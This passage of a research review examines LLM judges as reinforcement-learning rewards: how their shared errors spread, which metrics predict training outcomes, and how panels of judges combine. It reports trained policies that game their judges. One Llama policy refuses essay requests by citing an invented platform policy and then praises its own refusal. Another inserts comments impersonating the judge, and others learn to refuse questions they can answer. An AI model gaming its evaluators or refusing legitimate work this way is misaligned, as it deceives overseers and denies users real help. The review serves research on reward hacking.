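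To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a copy of its verdicts and changed only those 12 by hand. They did this with a lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and with a strict one.

| Grader | Former capitals refused if it accepts all 12 | If it rejects all 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 5% | 90% |
| Strict | 31% | 97% |

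The strict grader needed to reject only four of the 12 to bring refusals to 85%. The other model, Qwen, was less sensitive, and its refusals rose from 15% to 76% under the strict grader.

This is surprising because GRPO is normally protected from a judge that is too harsh on a whole question. Here the protection failed because "I don't know" earned 0.5 regardless of the judge's verdict. In a group where the judge wrongly rejected "Rome", any answer of "I don't know" scored higher. In the arithmetic experiments, rejecting right answers had only delayed learning, since the policy could change its format or language and still give the right answer. Here the policy could avoid the judge's mistake only by not answering, so the rejections did more than delay learning.

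The policy was also more extreme than the judge that trained it. In one case Yue and Vance measured, the judge rejected 84% of the correct former capitals that Llama gave and 46% of the correct present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused to give 89% of the former capitals but only 5% of the present-day ones, so it had learned to refuse nearly all of one category and answer nearly all of the other.

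Overall figures don't show the loss. With the lenient grader, the policy said "I don't know" to 6% to 8% of all test questions, whatever the 12 verdicts were. When Yue and Vance set four real AI judges to the same leniency, two of them led Llama to refuse 38% and 42% of the questions about former capitals that it could answer. Yet with those two judges, Llama gave a third as many wrong answers as it did with more lenient settings, and its overall true reward was about the same. A developer comparing these totals would probably have chosen the stricter setting. A jury of several judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges were unsure about the same answers.

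When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer for about 95% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it still had the information.

Preferences about the form of an answer spread as well. Policies trained with a grader that favoured long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy can write a long answer, praise itself or begin with "Certainly" whatever the question is, and it can recognise a question about a former state, but it can't use a memorised wrong answer on other questions. The experiments covered only short factual questions and fairly small models, and one attempt to find the same effect in another kind of task was inconclusive. Still, the difference between errors that spread to new questions and errors that don't helps to explain two cases in which repeatable errors did limited damage.

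### Errors that didn't grow

Programming tests often accept wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training. One group of models learned from the original tests for 250 short Python tasks, about three per task. Another group learned from about 100 extra tests per task, which caught many more errors, with everything else kept the same.

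The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, and the true gap was unlikely to exceed 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Inspection showed that about half of these programs were wrong. For the rest, the extra tests were usually at fault.

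Zhang argues that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. The untrained models wrote the same wrong programs on most of the tasks Zhang checked. The gaps in the tests also differed from task to task, so a wrong program that passed one task's tests was no help in passing another's. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that errors about single answers don't carry over to other questions. A rubric judge that gives credit for half-met criteria, by contrast, does so on every question, which may be why the policy exploited it more and more.

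The models in Zhang's study had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and most runs lasted 400 steps. A more capable model might find a trick that works against weak tests in general, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs.

Wrong answer keys do more harm, even though each one also affects only one question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the answer keys. Earlier researchers had tried this and reported little damage, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

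Researchers disagree about whether to call this exploitation. Gupta and Joshi call it an error that the policy can't exploit, since no trigger earns the reward on every question. Zhu and Kang write that the model exploits its own flawed habits, because it earned 149% more reward with the wrong keys than with the right ones. Both descriptions fit the results, because the model collected rewards for mistakes it was already inclined to make, but those mistakes were of little use on other questions.

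When every key is wrong, J is negative on the training questions, because the checker rejects all the right answers and accepts some wrong ones. On new questions, the model still did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Its accuracy should have collapsed if the damage had spread fully to those questions. Keys made of random numbers did more harm and left the model less accurate than before training, possibly because it learned to guess numbers, which it could do on any question.

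Real labelling mistakes can do as much harm as deliberately introduced ones. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones. A training method designed to compensate for wrong rewards didn't reliably help, and only correcting the labels restored the lost accuracy.

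## Which tests of a judge predict how training ends

No measurement made before training reliably shows that a judge is good enough, though some can show that it isn't, and others help in choosing between similar judges. Error rates alone don't predict how training ends. When policies were trained on scores with planted errors, one ended at 68% accuracy and another at 2%, even though the errors gave nearly the same Youden's index. Real judges make many kinds of error at once, so researchers have tested several judges on fixed answers, trained a policy with each, and checked whether the test results predicted the outcome.

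### An accuracy threshold for maths

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a threshold. Its test has 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong answer from a pool of 22 models. At least two people labelled each answer. The judge sees a reference answer and decides whether the model's answer matches it. A harder version contains 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two.

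They then used five judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a large set of maths problems, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. They tracked the model's accuracy on three other sets.

| Judge | Accuracy, main test | Youden's index, main test | Accuracy, hard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% |
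| math-verify (fixed rules) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% |

Training with the two judges above 90% produced clear gains, while Yan and colleagues warn that weaker judges may make the policy worse. If there is a threshold, the results from these five judges show only that it lies somewhere between 81% and 92%. A judge with an index of 0.62 and purely random errors should still train a better policy, but more slowly. If a judge with that index makes the policy worse, many of its errors must be repeatable.

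The threshold probably doesn't carry over to open-ended work, because these judges had reference answers. Without them, Qwen3-4B's accuracy falls from 92.0% to 74.4%, and none of the twelve models tested this way scored above 80.2%. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would do better, but they would still have no reference answers when judging short stories.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions and answers. The rule-based checker scores 85.6% on numerical answers but only 55% on multiple choice and 52% on text, so its average probably understates how well it checked the maths problems used in training. On the hard test, 71% of the answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 71%. Qwen3-4B scored only slightly higher but still trained a better policy.

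Two judges with similar average accuracy can also differ a lot on difficult answers. xVerify-0.5B, a small model trained to check answers, scores 82.5% on the main test and 78.1% on the hard one. Qwen3-1.7B is about as accurate on the main test but 27 points worse on the hard one.

### Judges without an answer key

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar comparison with judges that had no reference answers. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, already trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, then answered yes or no, without reasoning first, when asked if the final answer was correct. The reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to "yes".

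Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Wang also set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed. The table shows seven of the 12 policy–judge pairs.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers passed, before | Wrong answers passed, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy, before | Policy accuracy, step 150 |
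| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% | 99% | 61% | 47% |

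The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but the policies hardly improved at maths. With the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the 0.5B policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell by eight points. No pairing of judge and policy ever raised average accuracy by more than four points. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to their scoring. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points with the answer key, which could be chance.

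Most of the accepted mistakes were fluent solutions with an ordinary error. In one that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Gupta and Joshi suspected that tests on fixed answers understate how many false positives a policy will find. The gap was large in Wang's runs, where the best judge's false positive rate rose from 16% to 47%.

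A judge's AUC predicted how badly it would be fooled. Wang measured how far each judge's false positive rate had risen by steps 101 to 150, as a share of the gap between its starting rate and 100%. Across the 12 pairs, this share had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC, with a plausible range of −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges were also fooled less than smaller ones from the same family. AUC predicted poorly between families, since three judges with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.84 ended up passing from 76% to 89% of wrong answers.

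Wang looked for a better predictor than AUC by trying eight candidates on the first eight pairs. The one that looked best measures how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with the judge's score. Its correlation with the depth of fooling was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the formula and tested it on three new judges. The new measure ordered only two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three, and its average error was twice that of AUC. Three judges are too few to show that AUC is better (a random predictor would order them correctly one time in six), but the drop in performance is a reason for caution about any predictor that researchers choose after seeing the results.

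Wang found some evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that a judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own ability. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but it was half fooled after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. Twelve pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

These results also provide little evidence about judges that are weaker than the policy. Only the 0.6B judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many of the problems (58.5% compared with 61%). The policy fooled it almost completely, but did the same to a 1.5B judge, so an effect of size would have been hard to detect. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which further weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy led to faster hacking. All of Wang's results come from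 one kind of maths problem, small models and two to four runs per pair.

**Accuracy on training samples.** The share of right answers rose during training in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang tested two policies at step 50. Their accuracy had risen by 13 and 23 points when they sampled answers at random, but by only 0.4 and 3.5 points when they gave their most likely answer, and these smaller gains could be chance. The policies had mostly become more consistent in giving their usual answers. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key as the reward, so a rise of this kind doesn't show whether a judge is good or bad.

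### When the reference judge is fooled too

On open-ended tasks, researchers often use a stronger judge in place of an answer key. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b as their "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold-standard judge also scored those policies.

Judges that gave a score without reasoning were hacked at every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the fall.

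Policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The table shows these results alongside each judge's agreement with the gold judge before training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
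| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Hacked in a similar way |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement didn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement was hacked, while training with the one with the lowest produced a policy that the gold judge scored highly. Agreement was more useful for comparing judges of the same kind. Among three versions of the 8B reasoning judge, agreement was 0.80 for the one that wrote about 43 tokens (short pieces of text) before each score, 0.86 for the one that wrote about 200, and 0.89 for the one that wrote about 980. On average, the policies' gold scores improved in the same order.

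But the rising gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to fool the gold judge. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words about which habits to change to become successful, it refused, citing a made-up platform policy against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy. When they added rules against it to the gold judge's prompt, the judge still gave high scores.

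The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers, invented extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, and scored the policy about level with OpenAI's o3.

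A gold judge, whose scores stand in for the true reward, can expose only the errors it doesn't share with the training judge. A fall in the gold score is good evidence of reward hacking, because training pushes a policy to look better. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, because the policy may be exploiting errors that both judges share. This risk is probably greatest when the training judge has learned from the gold judge, since it may pick up the same weaknesses. Gao and colleagues also use a model's scores as the true reward, but the problem affects their curves less because their main finding is a fall in the gold score.

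### Better test results without better policies

A judge can improve on a fixed test without becoming more useful in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compares a 1.5-billion-parameter judge before and after special training to check maths answers. After that training, the judge accepted 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But policy training with the improved judge later collapsed, and even the best policy from before the collapse was little better than one trained with a rule-based checker alone. The researchers also tested xVerify and other specially trained judges, and Wang reads their results as showing that more accurate maths judges still get hacked, especially after such training.

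The choice of judge may matter less when the checklists are good. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter policy three times on the same questions and checklists, each time with a different judge.

| Judge used in training | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
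| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

These judges make different mistakes. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 18. Their overall agreement with the human checks was similar, at 83% and 81%. Training with the lenient judge led to about the same result as training with the strict one.

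One likely reason is that the checklists left the judges little to decide. A good criterion in *QUBRIC* contains the fact to look for, such as that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, instead of asking whether the explanation is accurate. Other judges' agreement with a reference judge averaged a kappa of 0.72 on criteria like this, compared with 0.61 on criteria that relied on the judge's own knowledge. Training also lasted only 60 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies needed hundreds of steps before their gold scores rose sharply, so a longer run might have revealed differences between the three judges.

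### How tied scores affect training

A judge's accuracy can fall while its usefulness rises. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small policies on medical and science questions with rubrics. In some runs the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in others it rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met it.

One test measured the tie rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that the judge scored equally. If the judge gives six of eight answers a score of 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the tie rate is 54%.

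The 0–10 ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, they also led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. But measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, this judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. A developer who chose the format by accuracy would usually have got the worse policy.

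The effect was small, however. In one of the clearer cases, scores on ResearchQA, a science test, rose from 0.557 to 0.589. With the weaker judge, ratings won only three of eight comparisons. Ratings won 10 of 16 comparisons overall, and chance alone would produce at least 10 wins about 23% of the time. The final grader was also gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues' policies had learned to fool.

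The judge's accuracy was a better guide to its usefulness in training when Zhang, Li and colleagues changed other parts of the procedure. Checking every criterion in a single call made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings and increased ties in seven. Training with single-call scores led to a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. The weaker judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list.

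The question can also cause ties. In one *QUBRIC* example, a rewritten question asked for a figure from a particular medical guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the group gave no training signal. When the researchers rewrote the question as a case the policy could reason about, 10 of 13 criteria separated the answers.

Training used only questions on which the untrained policy met between 20% and 50% of the criteria. Removing this filter lowered the score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts from 76.5 to 69.7, a much larger difference than any between the three judges.

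Reducing ties helps only if the new score differences reflect real differences in quality. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer that scores 7.1 when the other seven score 7.0 gets the same advantage as if it had scored 9 and the others 0. A finer scale can therefore turn a harmless tie into a large update in a random direction.

### Comparing differences with noise

Chen and colleagues screened judges by their signal-to-noise ratio, which can show whether a judge's scores differ more between answers than they vary from noise. Suppose a judge scores eight answers four times each, and repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four scores reduces the noise variance to 0.25. If the eight averages have a variance of 0.5, the remaining 0.25 comes from stable differences between answers, so the signal has a standard deviation of 0.5.

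The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.5, so a single score has a reliability of 0.2. By the formula for picking the best answer, one score per answer would achieve about 45% of the gain from a perfect judge, assuming all the stable differences are real differences in quality.

The test has to use answers to the same question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores and noise for the other 44.7%, which makes the ratio of their standard deviations 1.1. If the variance among answers to a single question were only a quarter of the variance between questions, that ratio would be 0.56 and the reliability 0.24.

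Chen and colleagues found the ratio predictive in practice but call it an imperfect diagnostic. For example, setting the temperature to 0 would raise the ratio without making the scores more accurate.

A developer with an answer key can also measure how much of the spread within a group is unrelated to correctness. Wang tried this as a predictor. On the first eight pairs it did as well as the one Wang chose, but it failed a check that left out the Llama judge.

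### What to measure before training

Two measurements seem necessary. The first is whether a judge's scores for different answers to the same question differ by more than the judge's own noise. If they don't, training will mostly reinforce answers that scored well by chance. The second is the judge's false positive rate on the policy's own answers, which the developer can check with an answer key or human graders. A judge that fails either test is a poor choice, but the best judge in Wang's study shows that passing both doesn't guarantee that training will end well. For checklists, Zhu recommends measuring the errors on each line, which shows a team which lines to rewrite.

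AUC, accuracy and agreement with a stronger judge are informative for comparing versions of the same judge, such as a larger model or one that reasons for longer. They are much less reliable for choosing between model families or ways of judging, and a threshold from one study shouldn't serve as a pass mark in another.

The most misleading figures can improve while the true reward doesn't. They include the training judge's own score, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers, and the score from a gold judge that may share the training judge's weaknesses. A short trial run can also mislead. A 100-step trial would have exposed flaws in most of Wang's judges, but Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges would still have looked sound.

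## Which ways of combining judges reduce exploitation

Even the best judge in Wang's maths experiments accepted far more wrong answers as training went on. A developer could add more judges, since one judge may reject a wrong answer that another accepts. This helps less the more often the judges make the same mistakes.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose k judges score an answer, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The sum of their errors has a variance of kσ² from the individual judges plus k(k − 1)φσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average score:

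error variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k

An average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If φ is 0, as the Spearman–Brown formula assumes, k judges count as k independent judges, and if φ is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the effective number stays below 1 ÷ φ, however many judges the developer adds.

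Kohli measured φ, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. Five of the judges would have been worth 1.96, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

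In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same error rates as the real panel reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a developer needs labelled answers to find out which judge is best.

Weighting the votes better hardly helped. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent voting, and on most datasets the improvement was much smaller. A method based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

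All nine judges also agreed on 319 pairs but were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so the "wrong" answer may be defensible. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Combining judges from different developers did little to make their errors more independent here. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

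*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a larger panel of 21 judges, made by running seven models with three prompts each. The judges checked facts about products in an online shop. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. No single judge beat the panel, but people never inspected 86% of the reference labels. Most labels were kept because the panel agreed with them, which inflates the panel's measured accuracy.

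Repeated calls to one judge help even less. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, leaving aside how strict each judge was, about 65% of a judge's error on a given topic was the same on every call. By the formula, eight calls are then equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

A model can still exploit a judge when its reward averages repeated calls to that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths without an answer key, using the average of eight verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The trained model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

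### Averages, medians, minimums and penalties

A developer with several scores for one answer must combine them into a single reward. Suppose five judges would each give an answer 5 out of 10, but a feature of the answer makes some of them give it 9. The table shows the reward under five rules. The last rule subtracts half the variance of the scores.

| Judges that overrate the answer | Average | Trimmed mean | Median | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
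| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Two | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Three | 7.4 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| All five | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Averaging five judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's error to a fifth. That may not be enough in GRPO, where an answer that scores above seven tied ones gets the same advantage however small its lead. Averaging helps only when real differences between the answers outweigh the remaining error.

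A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores, as in figure skating, protects against one faulty judge but not two. The median of five judges protects against two. Because working judges also give different scores, one faulty judge can still shift the result slightly under either rule. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on either.

If the reward is the minimum of the judges' scores, the policy gains nothing from exploiting a fault unless every judge shares it. But a single judge's mistake can then sink a good answer. If four judges rightly give an answer 9 and one wrongly gives it 1, the reward is 1. AI judges also differ so much in strictness that the strictest one will supply most of the minimums. Unless the developer first subtracts each judge's own average for the group, a panel of five may cost five times as much as one strict judge and produce nearly the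 same rewards.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the penalty for disagreement and found that half the variance in the judges' scores worked best when they picked the best of many answers. With this penalty, the policy loses more reward than it gains by fooling one or two judges out of five. The penalty also lowers the reward for an unusual but good answer that only some of the judges score highly.

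A developer can pick one judge at random each time instead of combining scores. This doesn't reduce bias on average and it adds noise, but it needs one call per answer instead of five. The developer should use the same judge for every answer in a group, so that differences in strictness between judges cancel out.

*AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, picks the judge's prompt at random so that the policy can't fit a single prompt, but its description of this defence includes no measurements. Changing the prompt can remove only the errors that depend on the prompt's wording, and Scarinci and colleagues' results suggest that most errors come from the judge model itself.

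### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

In the last row of the table, every rule gives 9. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no rule based only on the judges' scores could reliably do better. Suppose all the judges give a self-praising answer 9. The answer may deserve 9, or it may deserve 5 and they have all overrated it. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

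Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces. The average may therefore be accurate even when the judges disagree a lot, and it may be wrong even when they always agree, because they may all make the same errors.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit by assuming that quality is the strongest hidden factor moving several judges' scores together. It treats the other factors, such as a shared preference for long answers, as confounders and excludes them from the combined score. On 12 benchmarks, this reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8%.

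The assumption is reasonable when the answers vary widely in quality. It is less safe late in training, when the answers to a question may be about equally good and differ mainly in a feature that all the judges overrate. The method could then mistake that feature for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the assumption may fail. They tested the method on fixed benchmarks, not as a training reward.

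Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for combining five judges' scores to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The plain average picked a right answer for 12 problems and CARE for 11. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and weights based on the error correlations each picked 13, while the single judge that had looked best beforehand picked 9. None of the rules was reliably better than the average. The panel scored 2.8 percentage points higher than the five judges did individually, on average. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of its attempts right, so stronger models might give different results.

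### Requiring judges to agree

When judges give accept-or-reject verdicts, taking the minimum means rewarding an answer only if every judge accepts it. Suppose two judges each accept 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good answers and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones. Youden's index stays at 0.6 because both acceptance rates fall by 16 percentage points.

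If the judges' errors have a correlation of φ, both acceptance rates rise by φ × 0.2 × 0.8. With a correlation of 0.39, about what Kohli measured, the pair accepts 10% of bad answers and 70% of good ones, so the index is again 0.6.

A majority of three independent judges accepts 10.4% of bad answers and 89.6% of good ones, which raises the index to 0.79. If the judges' errors are correlated, the result also depends on how often all three are wrong together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine. Two simple models of how the errors overlap give the ranges in the last row of the table.

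The last two columns assume that 10% of the policy's answers are good. I calculated the learning speeds from Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors, adjusted for groups of eight answers.

| Rule | Bad accepted | Good accepted | J | Share of accepted answers that are good | Initial learning speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 20% | 80% | 0.60 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Both of two, independent | 4% | 64% | 0.60 | 64% | 1.16 |
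| Both of two, correlation 0.39 | 10% | 70% | 0.60 | 43% | 1.08 |
| Majority of three, independent | 10% | 90% | 0.79 | 49% | 1.40 |
| Majority of three, correlation 0.39 | 14–17% | 83–86% | 0.65–0.72 | 34–40% | 1.10–1.24 |

If the judges' errors are random, majority vote is the better rule. Requiring two judges to agree doubles the number of judge calls but speeds up learning by only 8% to 16%, partly because the stricter rule more often rejects all eight answers, which leaves nothing to learn from.

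If the errors are repeatable, requiring judges to agree may be better. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analysed, training favours whichever kind of rewarded answer is more common, good or bad. With one judge, 8% of all the policy's answers are good and accepted, while 18% are bad and accepted, so training favours bad answers. If two independent judges must both accept an answer, the figures fall to 6.4% and 3.6%, and training favours good answers. With a majority vote of three independent judges, the figures are nearly even, at 9.0% and 9.4%.

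With an error correlation of 0.39, requiring both judges to agree no longer keeps training from failing, because the policy starts with 7.0% accepted good answers and 9.2% accepted bad ones. Accepted good answers outnumber accepted bad ones only if the correlation is below about 0.22. Correlations among Kohli's pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a developer could look for a pair below that threshold but shouldn't expect to find one by choosing two well-known models.

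Requiring agreement can also cause more good answers to be rejected. If one judge rejects most good answers about former states and another rejects most good answers about rivers, the pair rejects most good answers on both topics. Where the policy can earn a reward by saying "I don't know", as in the experiments by Yue and Vance, it might learn to refuse questions on both. A majority vote rejects a good answer only when most of the judges reject it.

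### What happened when policies trained on panels

Researchers first tried panels made of reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a much larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. Coste and colleagues also ran tests with 25% of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

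With noisy labels, picking the best of up to 12,500 answers by the average score of five reward models eventually led to reward hacking. Using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement between the models avoided it. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model eliminated it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced final performance.

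These results are encouraging, but models that differ only in their random starting values share most of what they learned from the data. The larger reward model may have had some of the same weaknesses, in which case its scores would not have exposed them. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that panels were more useful when the models already differed before they were trained as reward models. Even then, all the members shared some failures, which the policy could exploit.

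Prompted judges have a worse record. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems, with a reward that depended on the probability that a judge answered "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the policy as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, then collapsed after much longer training. When they averaged four judges, adding models from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had learned stock phrases and patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

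Showing the judge the right answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. This small amount of outside evidence helped more than adding three judges, as one would expect from Afrin and Shihab's proof.

Yue and Vance tested a jury of five judges that accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The researchers made the jury as strict as their strictest single judges. By AUC, the usual measure, it was a better judge than its members, scoring 0.96 on Qwen's answers (compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for the individual judges) and 0.90 on Llama's (compared with 0.82 to 0.87).

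| Strict judge used in training | Former capitals Qwen refused to name | Former capitals Llama refused to name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single judges | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority of five judges | 85% | 95% |

Training against the jury harmed the policies about as much as training against the worst single judges. The jury rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former capitals, because its members rejected the same ones. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A panel can therefore be more accurate overall than a single judge without reducing the errors its members share.

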